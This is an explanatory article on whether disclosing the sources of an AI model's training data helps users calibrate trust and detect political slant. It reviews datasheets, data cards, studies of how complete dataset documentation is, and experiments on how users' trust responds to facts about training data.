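# Disclosing training data sources to help users judge how far to trust an AI model

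## Trust calibration, slant and the idea of disclosing sources

Source disclosure is a developer's statement of where an AI model's training data came from. It can range from one sentence about "publicly available web text" to the data itself, put online for anyone to search. Researchers proposed it as good documentation practice, and lawmakers have since made some of it compulsory. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies or bodies that develop a model and put it on the market, to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

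People have different reasons for wanting training data sources disclosed. Writers and publishers want to find out whether a company has used their work. For chatbot users, the argument is that knowing what a model learned from would help them judge how far to rely on it, and in particular to allow for slant, a systematic tilt in its answers toward one side, government, group or viewpoint. One lopsided answer about a border dispute may be chance, but a model that favors the same country in dispute after dispute has a slant. A user who sees only a few of those answers will probably miss it.

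For the argument to hold, facts about training sources must reveal something about slant, and they must reach somebody who can act on them.

### How a model gets its data

A language model takes in text at four points, and slant can enter at any of them.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer runs mostly web text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts well which word or word fragment comes next. Much of the text typically comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages issued in dated snapshots. Slant can enter here through the mix of texts. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the open datasets behind three model families and sorted them by political leaning. In the main pretraining set of Olmo 3, an open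 model from the Allen Institute for AI, few of the sampled documents leaned either way, but more leaned left (3.84%) than right (2.17%).

After pretraining, a model only continues text. Asked for the capital of France, it may well go on with a question about the capital of Germany. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) uses this example to explain why developers need a further stage, post-training. They first show the model prompts paired with good responses; about a thousand pairs can be enough. Then people rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer tunes the model to produce answers that would rank highly. Some developers now let another AI system do part of the ranking. Slant can enter through the choice of examples, the rankers' judgment and the rules the developer writes for them.

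Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, but that data can have a large effect. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven small open models, before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a series of invented disputes. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before post-training and favored it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. The test forces a choice between two options, so it could miss a leaning that the earlier version has but does not express in that format.

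Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one small version of Olmo 3 through every stage of training, testing arbitrary choices rather than politics. After the first post-training step, the model answered "Monarch" all 30 times it was asked to pick a random popular butterfly. Across 4,442 such prompts, the share on which the model kept returning to one answer rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8% after the first post-training step and 51.5% at the end. Most of the fixations that survived a rewording of the question were already there after pretraining, while post-training mainly added ones that did not survive it. This is a reason not to look for the origin of a model's leanings in a single stage of training.

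After training, the provider can still steer the model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies throughout a conversation. The experiments in *Political Plasticity* (2026) use system prompts to tell models to answer as a left-wing or right-wing political consultant. Providers can change these instructions overnight, normally without users seeing it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces a line that xAI added to the prompt of its chatbot Grok in July 2025, telling it to answer from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

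Many assistants search the web while composing an answer and draw on the pages they find. Those pages vary by question and by day, and any slant in them may carry over into the answer.

A statement about training data, however detailed, covers pretraining and post-training but not instructions or retrieved pages. Outsiders can also run an output audit, which tests for slant by asking the model questions and comparing its answers, without looking at the training data. An audit detects the combined effect of all of these but does not separate the causes, and Timoneda notes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given behavior.

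### What calibrated trust means

The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on machines in cockpits, ships and factories. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed why people rely on such machines too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

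Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. Trust is roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Trust beyond the system's ability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See also describe functional specificity, which is whether a person trusts each function of a system on its own merits or trusts the whole system equally. This matters a great deal for chatbots, because the same chatbot answers questions about tax law, football and Taiwan and may not be equally good at all of them. For a language model, trust calibration therefore means matching how far one relies on it for each task to how reliable it is at that task.

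Suppose a user accepts 90% of a model's answers on every topic, and the model is right 90% of the time on topic A and 60% of the time on topic B. The user's acceptance rate happens to match the model's accuracy on topic A, but it is 30 points too high on topic B. The provider then adds a notice that the model learned from web text that may contain biases, and the user becomes a little warier and accepts 75% of answers on both topics.

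Suppose the user asks 200 questions on each topic, cannot tell right answers from wrong ones within a topic, and looks up the answer elsewhere whenever they do not accept the model's.

| | Accepted on A | Accepted on B | Answers looked up | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | 180 | 180 | 40 | 90 |
| After the notice | 150 | 150 | 100 | 75 |
| Acceptance matched to each topic | 180 | 120 | 100 | 66 |

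The notice has changed trust without calibrating it. Fewer wrong answers get through, at the price of 60 more searches, but the user now distrusts the model by 15 points on topic A and still overtrusts it by 15 points on topic B. The average gap between reliance and reliability is 15 points, exactly what it was before. A pooled measurement would hide this completely, because 75% is also the model's average accuracy over the two topics, so the user would look perfectly calibrated. The same 100 searches, divided according to the model's reliability on each topic, would have let through 66 wrong answers instead of 75. (Matching the rates is a standard for judging trust and does not by itself minimize errors: a user who spent all 100 searches on topic B would let through only 60.)

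In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of studies on user trust, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out that lower trust makes overtrust less likely but also reduces reliance overall, including where reliance would be correct. It helps if users can recognize when they have reason not to rely on the AI.

Users find it harder to judge how far to trust a model when its answers are slanted than when they are simply wrong. Many contested questions have no agreed answer to check against, so users need to know which topics the model's answers are slanted on and in which direction. A notice that the model may be biased doesn't include this information.

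Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust: performance (how well the system does its job), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Source disclosure mostly provides information about process. To judge a language model's performance from it, users have to make a long inference from a set of websites, through post-training and the provider's instructions, to a particular answer, such as one about Taiwan.

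### Three routes from disclosure to better trust

That inference could be useful in three ways. Users could read the disclosure and adjust how far they trust the model. An auditor (anyone who examines a model for others, such as a regulator, researcher, journalist or hired assessor) could read it and warn users. Or the provider, knowing that outsiders will read the disclosure, could choose its data more carefully, which would improve the model even for users who never read it.

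Governments have long required companies to publish facts about their products and practices. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared eighteen such policies, including nutrition labels and reports on toxic pollution. They describe an action cycle in which a company publishes information, users change their choices because of it, and the company notices and changes its practices. Users act on the information only if it helps with a decision they face, fits the way they already decide, and makes sense to them. The hygiene grades of A, B or C that Los Angeles restaurants post at the entrance meet all of these conditions. The safety sheets that American employers post about hazardous chemicals do much worse, and in one study workers understood only about 60% of what was in them.

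For an ordinary user, a statement of training sources is closer to the chemical sheet. A person who asks a chatbot about a war would have to find the documentation elsewhere and then work out what the presence of Common Crawl implies for the answer. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who build or use AI systems at work. Those who only used the systems had the most difficulty with trust calibration, which suggests that a need exists. Yet two people who used chatbots in human resources did not know what data the models might have learned from, and a doctor who was curious about training data called it a luxury that takes time. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this is, and experiments with users are a better test. Whatever the experiments find, another condition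 from Fung and colleagues applies, which is that people need a choice for information to be of much use to them. A restaurant grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant, and an employee whose company supplies a single assistant is in much the same position.

The case for auditors has more historical support. American banks must publish data on their mortgage lending. Fung and colleagues report that few mortgage applicants consult it, but community organizations and federal regulators use it to press banks over discrimination. Investors similarly rely on brokers and analysts to read most company accounts. The philosopher Onora O'Neill reaches a compatible view in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002). She argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more of it, and that people can place trust well only when they can trace a claim to its source and run some checks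 on it. Institutions should therefore give their accounts to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence.

If users rely on auditors, they must decide whether to trust the auditor. O'Neill sees little reason to expect openness to increase trust unless people already trust those who sort and assess the information. An auditor can also test a language model's outputs without any disclosure, so a list of sources is useful to the auditor only if it adds something to those tests, for instance by helping to choose the questions. If one government's news outlets supply much of the training text about a region, the auditor has reason to test the model on that region first.

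Some evidence also supports the hope that disclosure will lead providers to choose their data more carefully. Fung and colleagues observe that companies sometimes improve before the public reacts, to protect their market share or reputation. When American law required chief executives to sign their companies' reports on toxic pollution, some said they had to attend to the total for the first time. But managers generally change their practices only when they expect users' reactions to affect something they care about, such as profit or reputation. A provider that expects neither users nor auditors to read its disclosure has little reason to change its data.

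Publicity can also make disclosure worse. O'Neill warns that people who know everything they write will become public may massage the truth or write bland, uninformative reports. A provider that expects its disclosure to be public can likewise make its description vaguer without changing its data. The result is performative disclosure, which satisfies a formal requirement or improves an image but gives readers nothing to act on.

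### Five levels of detail

How much a reader can check depends first on how much the provider discloses. The table sorts disclosures into five levels of detail, with an example of each. The examples for named datasets and for a searchable corpus come from real models, and the other three are invented.

| Level of detail | What the provider discloses | Specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Category statement | Kinds of source, without names | "Publicly available web pages, licensed content and data from users" |
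| Named datasets | The names of the collections used | Pretraining data of the model Falcon2-11B: RefinedWeb |
| Domain list | The websites from which content came | example.com, example.org, example.net |
| Composition by share | How much each source or kind of source contributed | "News 12%, forums 20%, reference works 5%, other web pages 63%" |
| Searchable corpus | The data itself, in a form outsiders can search | Dolci-Instruct-SFT, about 2.15 million post-training examples for Olmo 3, in which Vo and colleagues looked for the origin of the model's stock answers |

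A provider can disclose at one level without disclosing at the levels before it. It may list domains without giving shares, or give a breakdown by share without naming any website. It can also use different levels for different stages of training, for example by naming its pretraining datasets while describing its post-training data in a single category statement.

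## Datasheets and data cards

The idea of a standard form for describing training data comes from the electronics industry, where manufacturers publish a datasheet for every component with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet too. They posted a first draft in March 2018, and Microsoft, Google and IBM soon began trying the form in some product teams.

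"Datasheets for Datasets" proposes a form for documenting datasets because a bias in one can spread to every system that uses it, much as a faulty capacitor can disrupt a whole circuit. The form is for people who create datasets and developers who choose among them. The paper suggests that policymakers, consumer advocates and communities affected by a model might also find it valuable, but the questions suit people who work with data professionally.

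### Seven groups of questions

A datasheet covers a dataset's motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (including cleaning and labeling), uses, distribution and maintenance. Creators read all the questions before they collect anything and answer them as the work proceeds. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage simple yes-or-no answers. They tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies, who tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section. The final version spreads them across the other sections.

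None of the questions mentions political slant, but several are closely related to it. The table gives one invented entry from each group for a hypothetical university laboratory's dataset of 2 million English-language news articles from 40 outlets.

| Group | Specimen entry | What a reader learns about slant |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | "We built the dataset to train programs that summarize news. A media foundation paid for it." | Who might have had an interest in the selection |
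| Composition | "The sample is not representative: one state news agency supplies 30% of the articles." | The likeliest source of a tilt, and its weight |
| Collection process | "We downloaded articles from 2015 to 2023 from outlets that allow free reuse." | Newspapers that charge their readers are probably missing |
| Preprocessing | "We removed duplicates, articles under 100 words and text that a quality filter rejected." | Nothing, unless the laboratory adds how much the filter removed from each outlet |
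| Uses | "Do not use the dataset to train models that answer questions about current politics." | That there is a problem, but not in which direction |
| Distribution | "Free download under a research license." | Nothing |
| Maintenance | "We plan no updates. Please send corrections to the laboratory." | Only that coverage ends in 2023 |

The composition entry would be the most useful one to an auditor, but it still leaves out a good deal. Suppose 50,000 of the articles cover a border dispute between the agency's country and its neighbor, and the agency wrote 40,000 of them. The agency then supplies 80% of the articles on that topic, but no question in the form prompts the laboratory to report this.

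The laboratory could also have written "English-language news articles from a range of outlets". That would be true, but nobody could infer anything about the border dispute from it. The form determines which subjects creators write about, but they choose the level of detail. Gebru and colleagues do not offer a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains or as a tool for tracking where each item came from, so a reader who doubts an entry has to look at the data.

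### Data statements and data cards

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, a form specifically for language data. *Right the Docs* (Reid and Williams, 2023), a study of documentation for voice recordings, lists its contents as the demographics of the people whose language it is and of the annotators who labeled it, and the setting the language comes from. These details are somewhat more relevant to viewpoint than most of a datasheet. For the news dataset, a data statement would show that many of the writers worked for a state agency and that the annotators were, say, all students in one country.

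Google's version is the data card. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes how 24 months of work with 12 teams at a large technology company produced 22 cards. The template has 31 themes. It is made up of blocks, each with a title, a question and a space for the answer, arranged in rows whose answers grow more detailed from left to right. Pushkarna and colleagues call the first block in a row a telescope. It holds a question general enough for any dataset, often with boxes to tick. The next block, a periscope, is for particulars such as figures or a table, and the microscope after it is for a written explanation of the decisions behind those particulars.

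In a data card for a news dataset, a row about political skew might start with a ticked box ("known skew: yes"), called a telescope. Next might come a table showing each of the 40 outlets' share of the data (a periscope), then an explanation of why the laboratory left out paywalled newspapers (a microscope). Pushkarna and colleagues found that telescopes were the easiest to answer and the least useful. Microscopes were the hardest, because a team has to write down things it knows but has never recorded, and these answers helped readers judge risks.

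The 31 themes include the original sources of the data, any known "correlations, biases, skews", and the geopolitical representation of people in it. A team can therefore use a data card to report slant it knows about, but the card will omit any skew that nobody has looked for.

Pushkarna and colleagues designed data cards only for readers who review a dataset or decide how it is used, and who can call on technical expertise. They concluded that users of the finished product need different explanations, placed inside the product.

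### Do engineers use them?

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets on 23 people who work with machine learning, some of them still students, a group close to the datasheets' intended readers. All were given an assignment from a chain of jewelry stores that wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras and later recognize repeat offenders and suspicious behavior. They also received 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had picked so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet. All participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned their approach, then answered interview questions that moved gradually toward ethics.

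Ten of the 11 participants with a datasheet read at least part of it. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical issue, such as privacy or the lack of darker-skinned faces, before anyone prompted them, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet. The other eight without a datasheet all mentioned an issue in the interview, five of them only when Boyd asked directly. The one participant who ignored the datasheet never mentioned an ethical issue.

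The result favors datasheets, but the study had only 23 participants. If the datasheet had made no difference, a gap this wide in its favor would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. Boyd adds that participants without a datasheet may have noticed just as much but thought it irrelevant to the task. The datasheet was also unusually candid. It stated that the photographs came from a website with mostly white and male users, and that the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to this use. A vaguer datasheet might have had much less effect.

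One participant read in the datasheet that the pictures came from Photobucket, a photo-sharing site, and reasoned that "whatever the demographics are for Photobucket, that's what I can expect in here". The case for disclosing sources rests on this kind of inference, from where data came from to how it may be skewed. Bender and Friedman had hoped for something like this, arguing that a plain description of a dataset can lead readers to its likely effects without any direct question about ethics. Another participant joked through most of the datasheet but began to feel uncomfortable after reading that nobody had analyzed how the dataset might affect the people in it. The four participants who proposed finding a different dataset all had the datasheet.

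These readers knew that face recognition often works badly on groups missing from the training data, and they were free to reject the dataset. Chatbot users usually have neither that knowledge nor that choice. Anyone could also see the skew by scrolling through the photographs. A skew in 2 million news articles is much harder to spot by reading a sample, so a datasheet could matter more there, though readers would need more reasoning to infer the model's answers from the list of outlets.

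Engineers often have no such sheet. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners in 28 organizations that found documentation of public datasets is "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". Reid and Williams interviewed 13 people who work with voice or similar data and examined the documentation of nine voice datasets. They found it fragmentary and too inconsistent for engineers to compare datasets easily. One interviewee, who needed a balance of male and female speakers, described digging deep into a collection for that information and sometimes never finding it.

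Practitioners juggle competing demands from their organizations and may not put documentation first, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of research on how they document data. Reid and Williams quote a Microsoft study in which researchers called current documentation "largely ad-hoc and myopic". *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed forms and 22 studies of how such forms work in practice. Recurring obstacles included weak incentives, a lack of time and money, and forms that fit badly into people's daily work.

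### How much of the forms people fill in

Datasheets have been more successful as an idea than in practice. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the papers that introduced datasheets and model cards (the equivalent form for a finished model) have more than 2,000 citations each. It also cites studies that found the documents people produce inconsistent and incomplete.

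*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), the largest count of dataset documentation, examined all 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share datasets and models, in March 2023. Only 7,433 of them (30.9%) had a card with any text, although these accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% of the cards had some content in all five sections that Hugging Face suggests, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

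In those 100 popular cards, the sections on the dataset's description and structure together made up about 70% of the text, while the section on biases, social impact and limitations made up 2.1%. A card can therefore count as complete with almost nothing in the section where readers would look for bias. Discussions of bias were mostly about underrepresented groups, such as too few female speakers, or errors from collection and labeling.

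Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four platforms, for the information a datasheet should contain. Their work first appeared in 2023, so it describes documentation from around that time.

| Information | Datasets that supply it, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the data | 95 |
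| Number of items | 90 |
| How the creators acquired the data | 53 |
| Sampling, cleaning and labeling | 39 |
| Period of collection | 19 |
| Who paid for the dataset | 6 |
| Possible biases or offensive content | 3 |
| Uses to avoid | 2 |

The rows that would most help users judge slant are near the bottom. Rondina and colleagues also noticed that authors reliably supplied information when a platform had a field for it and otherwise left it out, which suggests that platforms could raise some of these numbers fairly easily by adding fields.

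Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used a tool to generate a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Only 38,542 of the models (39%) listed any dataset. On average, the inventories filled 19.5% of the fields for model documentation. Practically all the inventories included a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The tool works from each model's page, so it may miss datasets named only in a linked paper, which people choosing a model on the platform will often miss too.

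### One form, thousands of datasets

A datasheet describes one dataset, but a large language model may learn from thousands. One team that worked with Pushkarna and colleagues needed about 20 hours for a data card. At that rate, 2,000 datasets would take 40,000 hours, or some twenty years of full-time work for one person, which a large provider could afford. The larger problem is that authors under pressure take shortcuts. Pushkarna and colleagues saw teams copy a finished card from a similar dataset and leave the old answers in place, which spread errors from card to card. They also saw authors write "N/A" when they were unsure of the answer.

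A bigger difficulty is that many datasets consist of other datasets or millions of web pages. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that the creators of such collections often cannot find out who wrote the text or ask for consent. A datasheet for a dataset made from Common Crawl could truthfully describe the items only as "web pages".

Each source's share can also change when a provider filters and mixes datasets. Suppose a provider takes the laboratory's 2 million news articles and applies its own quality filter, which keeps 90% of the agency's neatly edited articles and 40% of everything else. That leaves 540,000 articles from the agency and 560,000 from the other 39 outlets, so the agency's share rises from 30% to 49%. The laboratory's datasheet is still accurate, but it will badly mislead anyone who relies on it to judge the model. A set of 2,000 accurate datasheets would have the same defect.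 Readers would need a description of the final mixture, with each source's share after filtering, and a separate description for post-training. Winecoff and Bogen recommend documenting each stage of a model that developers build in stages.

Only the provider can describe its training mixture unless it releases the data. When outsiders have access to a dataset, they can document it themselves. For example, Reid and Williams mention that Bandy and Vincent wrote a datasheet for an existing text collection.

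### The case for writing a sheet that few people read

Defenders of datasheets answer most of these objections by arguing that the form's main benefit is to the person who fills it in. Gebru and colleagues say the main goal for dataset creators is careful reflection. They therefore oppose automating the process, despite the convenience, and want creators to see the questions early enough to change their plans.

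Pushkarna and colleagues describe a team that had made a dataset of Wikipedia biographies for testing translation software. Writing the data card led the team to question how it had selected and reviewed the entries and to rethink some design decisions. The project took longer but, in their judgment, produced a better dataset. In their second example, a team had labeled the apparent age of people in photographs, and its card showed that nearly 40% of the labels were "unknown". After reviewers asked why, the team added an explanation that many of the people were too small in the picture to judge. Similarly, the news laboratory would have to work out each outlet's share before writing it down, and might then look for articles to balance the agency's.

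The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence on readers. The two examples come from Google researchers describing their own format, without a comparison group, and Boyd's participants read a datasheet but did not write one. People who copy an old card skip the reflection. Winecoff and Bogen list ethical deliberation among the ways documentation could improve AI governance, but they also found that employees who notice a problem cannot always act on it.

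If the benefit of a datasheet comes from writing it, a company can gain that benefit without publishing it. Winecoff and Bogen note that thorough documentation inside a company does not mean that outsiders will see it. A provider that keeps its datasheets private might well build a less slanted model, but users and auditors could not tell. Publication would let them check, but it would also give the people writing the datasheet a reason to withhold information. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet can reveal proprietary information and expose a company to legal risk. A detailed list of training sources may do both.

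## What ordinary users do with facts about training data

Unlike the engineers in Boyd's study, who could have asked for a different dataset, most people use only the finished system and have to decide how far to rely on it. Several research teams have shown such people facts about a system's training data and then measured their trust. Most of the systems classified images or helped with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Because the researchers know how well the system performs, and often fix its performance in advance, they can check whether the facts brought trust closer to the level that performance justified or simply raised or lowered it.

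### Skews that most people miss

*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) reports three online experiments with 769 people in total. Participants saw a prototype that supposedly recognized emotions in faces, along with examples of its training photographs. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black, so a program trained on them could learn to treat race as a sign of mood. The second tested the effect of leaving groups out, for example by showing only white faces in both categories. The third had equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared five sets of photographs: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, only white faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

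When the researchers then asked whether the system treated racial groups equally, most participants noticed no bias. In Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, Sundar says the team was surprised that people missed the pattern "even when it was staring them in the face". Participants did perceive bias when they saw the system misread Black faces and read white faces correctly, and they then ignored the training photographs. Black participants were more likely than white participants to see a problem in the training photographs, mainly when all the unhappy faces were Black.

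The photographs gave people enough information to expect more mistakes on one group than on another, but did little to help them calibrate their trust. This was also an easy case, because a person can take in a page of faces at a glance but not a few billion web pages.

The result for Black participants suggests that people notice a skew more readily when it works against them. Similarly, participants in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) trusted a biased loan model more if they thought it would approve their own application. If political slant works the same way, the users whose side a chatbot favors will be the least likely to notice it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants rated a chatbot's answers to political questions as more trustworthy than its other answers. The researchers suspect that people had asked questions that already fit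 their politics.

### Good news about the data raises trust, deserved or not

Participants in the experiments above had to spot the problem themselves, but Chen and Sundar also tried telling people something favorable. In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), they showed some of 597 participants that the training photographs were racially diverse, or that the people who had labeled them were. Either cue led participants to expect a fairer system and to trust it more. Chen and Sundar assigned the cues at random, so the extra trust did not reflect any difference in the system's performance.

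Outside the laboratory, diverse photographs probably do make such a program fairer, so it was reasonable for participants to think so. But a provider can truthfully advertise diverse data for a system that still fails one group. The researchers had hoped that inviting users to give feedback would make up for this. According to Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*, the invitation did not significantly change people's willingness to use a biased system and lowered their willingness to use an unbiased one.

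In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) varied both the quality of the data and the performance of the system. They told 430 people that volunteers had labeled the emotions in nearly 10,000 photographs of faces and that a program had learned from the labeled photographs, though no such program existed. Participants saw a sample in which either every label was right or half were wrong, such as smiling faces marked as sad, and rated how credible the training data was. Then a third of them saw the program classify four faces correctly, and a third saw it get two white faces right and two Black faces wrong. The rest saw no results.

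Correct labels raised the credibility of the data by about 3 points on a 7-point scale. The table shows how credibility related to cognitive trust, the belief that a system is competent and reliable, measured on the same scale.

| What participants saw the program do | Trust if they found the data hardly credible | Moderately credible | Highly credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
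| Classify all four faces correctly | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Misread both Black faces | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

People who had seen no results relied heavily on the data, and they were right to, because a program that learns from wrong labels will usually be worse. Once they had seen the program fail on Black faces, the quality of the data no longer affected their opinion of it, which was also reasonable.

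Chen and Sundar also asked whether participants would act on the program's advice. Among people who had watched it misread both Black faces, correct labels still raised willingness to do so by 1.4 to 1.8 points. The errors had lowered these people's opinion of the program, but their good impression of its data still made them more willing to use it. Chen and Sundar suggest that participants may have taken two errors in four examples for a one-time mistake. Participants only said what they intended to do, and none had to rely on the program.

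This experiment is the best evidence that ordinary people can use facts about training data, but the information it tested was very different from a list of websites. A smiling face marked "sad" is an obvious error that makes the program worse, and few entries in a list of websites would reveal a problem so clearly.

Facts that look informative can do more harm than no facts. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that supposedly predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. Its only rule was that Black men fail and everyone else passes. Because most candidates in the data had passed, the model was right 93.7% of the time, slightly below the 94.8% it would have reached by predicting that everyone passes.

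The researchers asked 83 people to judge eight candidates with the model's predictions available. One group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a line about who made the model. Another also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with the people in the training data, and short profiles of similar people from that data. All the added information was true, and none of it revealed the rule.

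The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and trusted it more than the group with the least information did. People with the least information were the most likely to report a problem with race or gender (12 of 28 did). Nobody worked out the rule. Correll and colleagues note that the extra material mostly repeated information about the training data.

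In this case, disclosure clearly made participants' trust match the model's reliability less well. The researchers had chosen the facts to mislead, the sample was small, and the design can't separate the effect of the training-data charts from that of the other additions. Still, the result suggests that performative disclosure, such as a long, accurate but uninformative statement of sources, can do harm, because these participants trusted the model more without learning anything useful.

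### Bad news lowers trust more easily than it changes decisions

For *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) adapted Gebru and colleagues' datasheet for ordinary people, turning its questions into short answers about how developers collected the data, whom it represents, what it is suitable for and what problems it has. They tested a draft on 17 people and dropped the entries these readers found least useful, which covered the dataset's creators, funding and maintenance. But a dataset's creators and funders are among the better clues to political slant, so a form that people like may leave out what they need to detect that slant.

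In the main study, 27 people read explanations of the training data for four imaginary systems. The data for a program that advises on bail and one that reads facial expressions had obvious warning signs, such as small samples and lopsided demographics. The data for a university admissions program and a voice recognition program were fairly balanced. Median trust was 31 for the balanced systems and 26.5 for those with warning signs, on a scale from 6 to 42. Fairness ratings were also lower for the systems with warning signs, at 17.5 compared with 22.5 on a scale from 4 to 28. Beginners and people with training in machine learning did not differ significantly. One participant noticed that most of the applicants in the admissions data came from Canada and predicted that the program would favor Canadians.

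Trust moved in the right direction here, but the study shows little about how much the explanations contributed, because everyone saw an explanation for every system. The warning signs also always belonged to the same two systems, and people may be more suspicious of software that helps decide who goes to jail. Participants spent nearly eight minutes on each system, including the questionnaire, which is far longer than most people would spend on a chatbot's documentation. Five of the 27 said that the mere presence of an explanation increased their trust. Twenty-two thought explanations were unnecessary for low-stakes uses such as video recommendations, and many people would probably consider a casual question to a chatbot low-stakes too.

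Lower trust is useful only if it changes people's decisions. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of a model deliberately biased against women. Each participant judged ten applicants, read about the bias, then judged ten more. In both rounds the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. For some participants the model used gender directly, and for others it used the applicant's university and marked down graduates of women's colleges.

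The notice between the rounds said that the model's approval rate for women was about 65% of the rate for men, and that a ratio under 80% suggests discrimination. Some participants in the university version also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men in the training data.

On its own, the notice did not significantly change people's ratings of the model's fairness or their decisions. With the chart added, more people recognized that the model was unfair, but they did not approve women and men more equally. In the university version, decisions became fairer only when participants could also see how much each detail about an applicant had counted toward the prediction. They then overruled the model more often when it had predicted that a woman would pay late, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

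This success was partial. Without the notice, the detailed explanations had made decisions less fair, apparently because they gave people reasons to accept the model's output. Participants who had both the explanations and the notice did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither. Everybody read the notice before the second round, so practice could also explain some of the change between rounds.

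Goyal and colleagues told participants which group the model disfavored and by how much. One participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to." Source disclosure leaves users to infer both the disfavored group and the size of the bias. If telling people about a measured bias barely affected their decisions, listing the websites behind a possible bias is unlikely to do better.

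### What people see counts for more than what they read

Few experiments measure calibration directly by comparing each person's trust with the system's accuracy. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) did so with 418 people in the UK, who each judged 15 predictions by a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. The researchers prepared five sets of 15 cases, and the program was more accurate on some sets than on others. They also gave each person one of five introductions. One had no examples, and others showed high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions, or one of each. The fullest also showed that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the prediction.

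Averaged across several measures of accuracy, the set of cases a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and accuracy, while the introductions added about 3%. Some of that contrast comes from the method, because a person who rates every prediction 70% will look well calibrated on an easy set and badly calibrated on a hard one without having noticed any difference. In the trust ratings themselves, the cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introductions another 5.4%. Only the introduction that demonstrated a weakness differed from the one without examples, and only in some of the analyses. Calibration did not improve as people worked through the 15 cases.

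The study did not concern training data, but its results fit the experiments on faces, where participants largely forgot the photographs once they had watched the system work. In Lee and See's terms, people prefer information about performance to information about process. This is sensible when people can see how well a system performs. Anyone can see that a program has called a smiling person sad, but slant is rarely visible in a single chatbot answer. Chatbot users therefore need outside information more than users of a face classifier do, but the experiments give little reason to think they would use it well.

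### Warnings in conversations with chatbots

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tells chatbot users where the training text came from and then measures their trust. The evidence on training data comes from studies of image classifiers and small decision aids, which have narrow tasks and outcomes that researchers can score. Two papers from 2026 test disclosure in live political conversations with chatbots, but the disclosures concern the instructions a chatbot may have received, not its training data.

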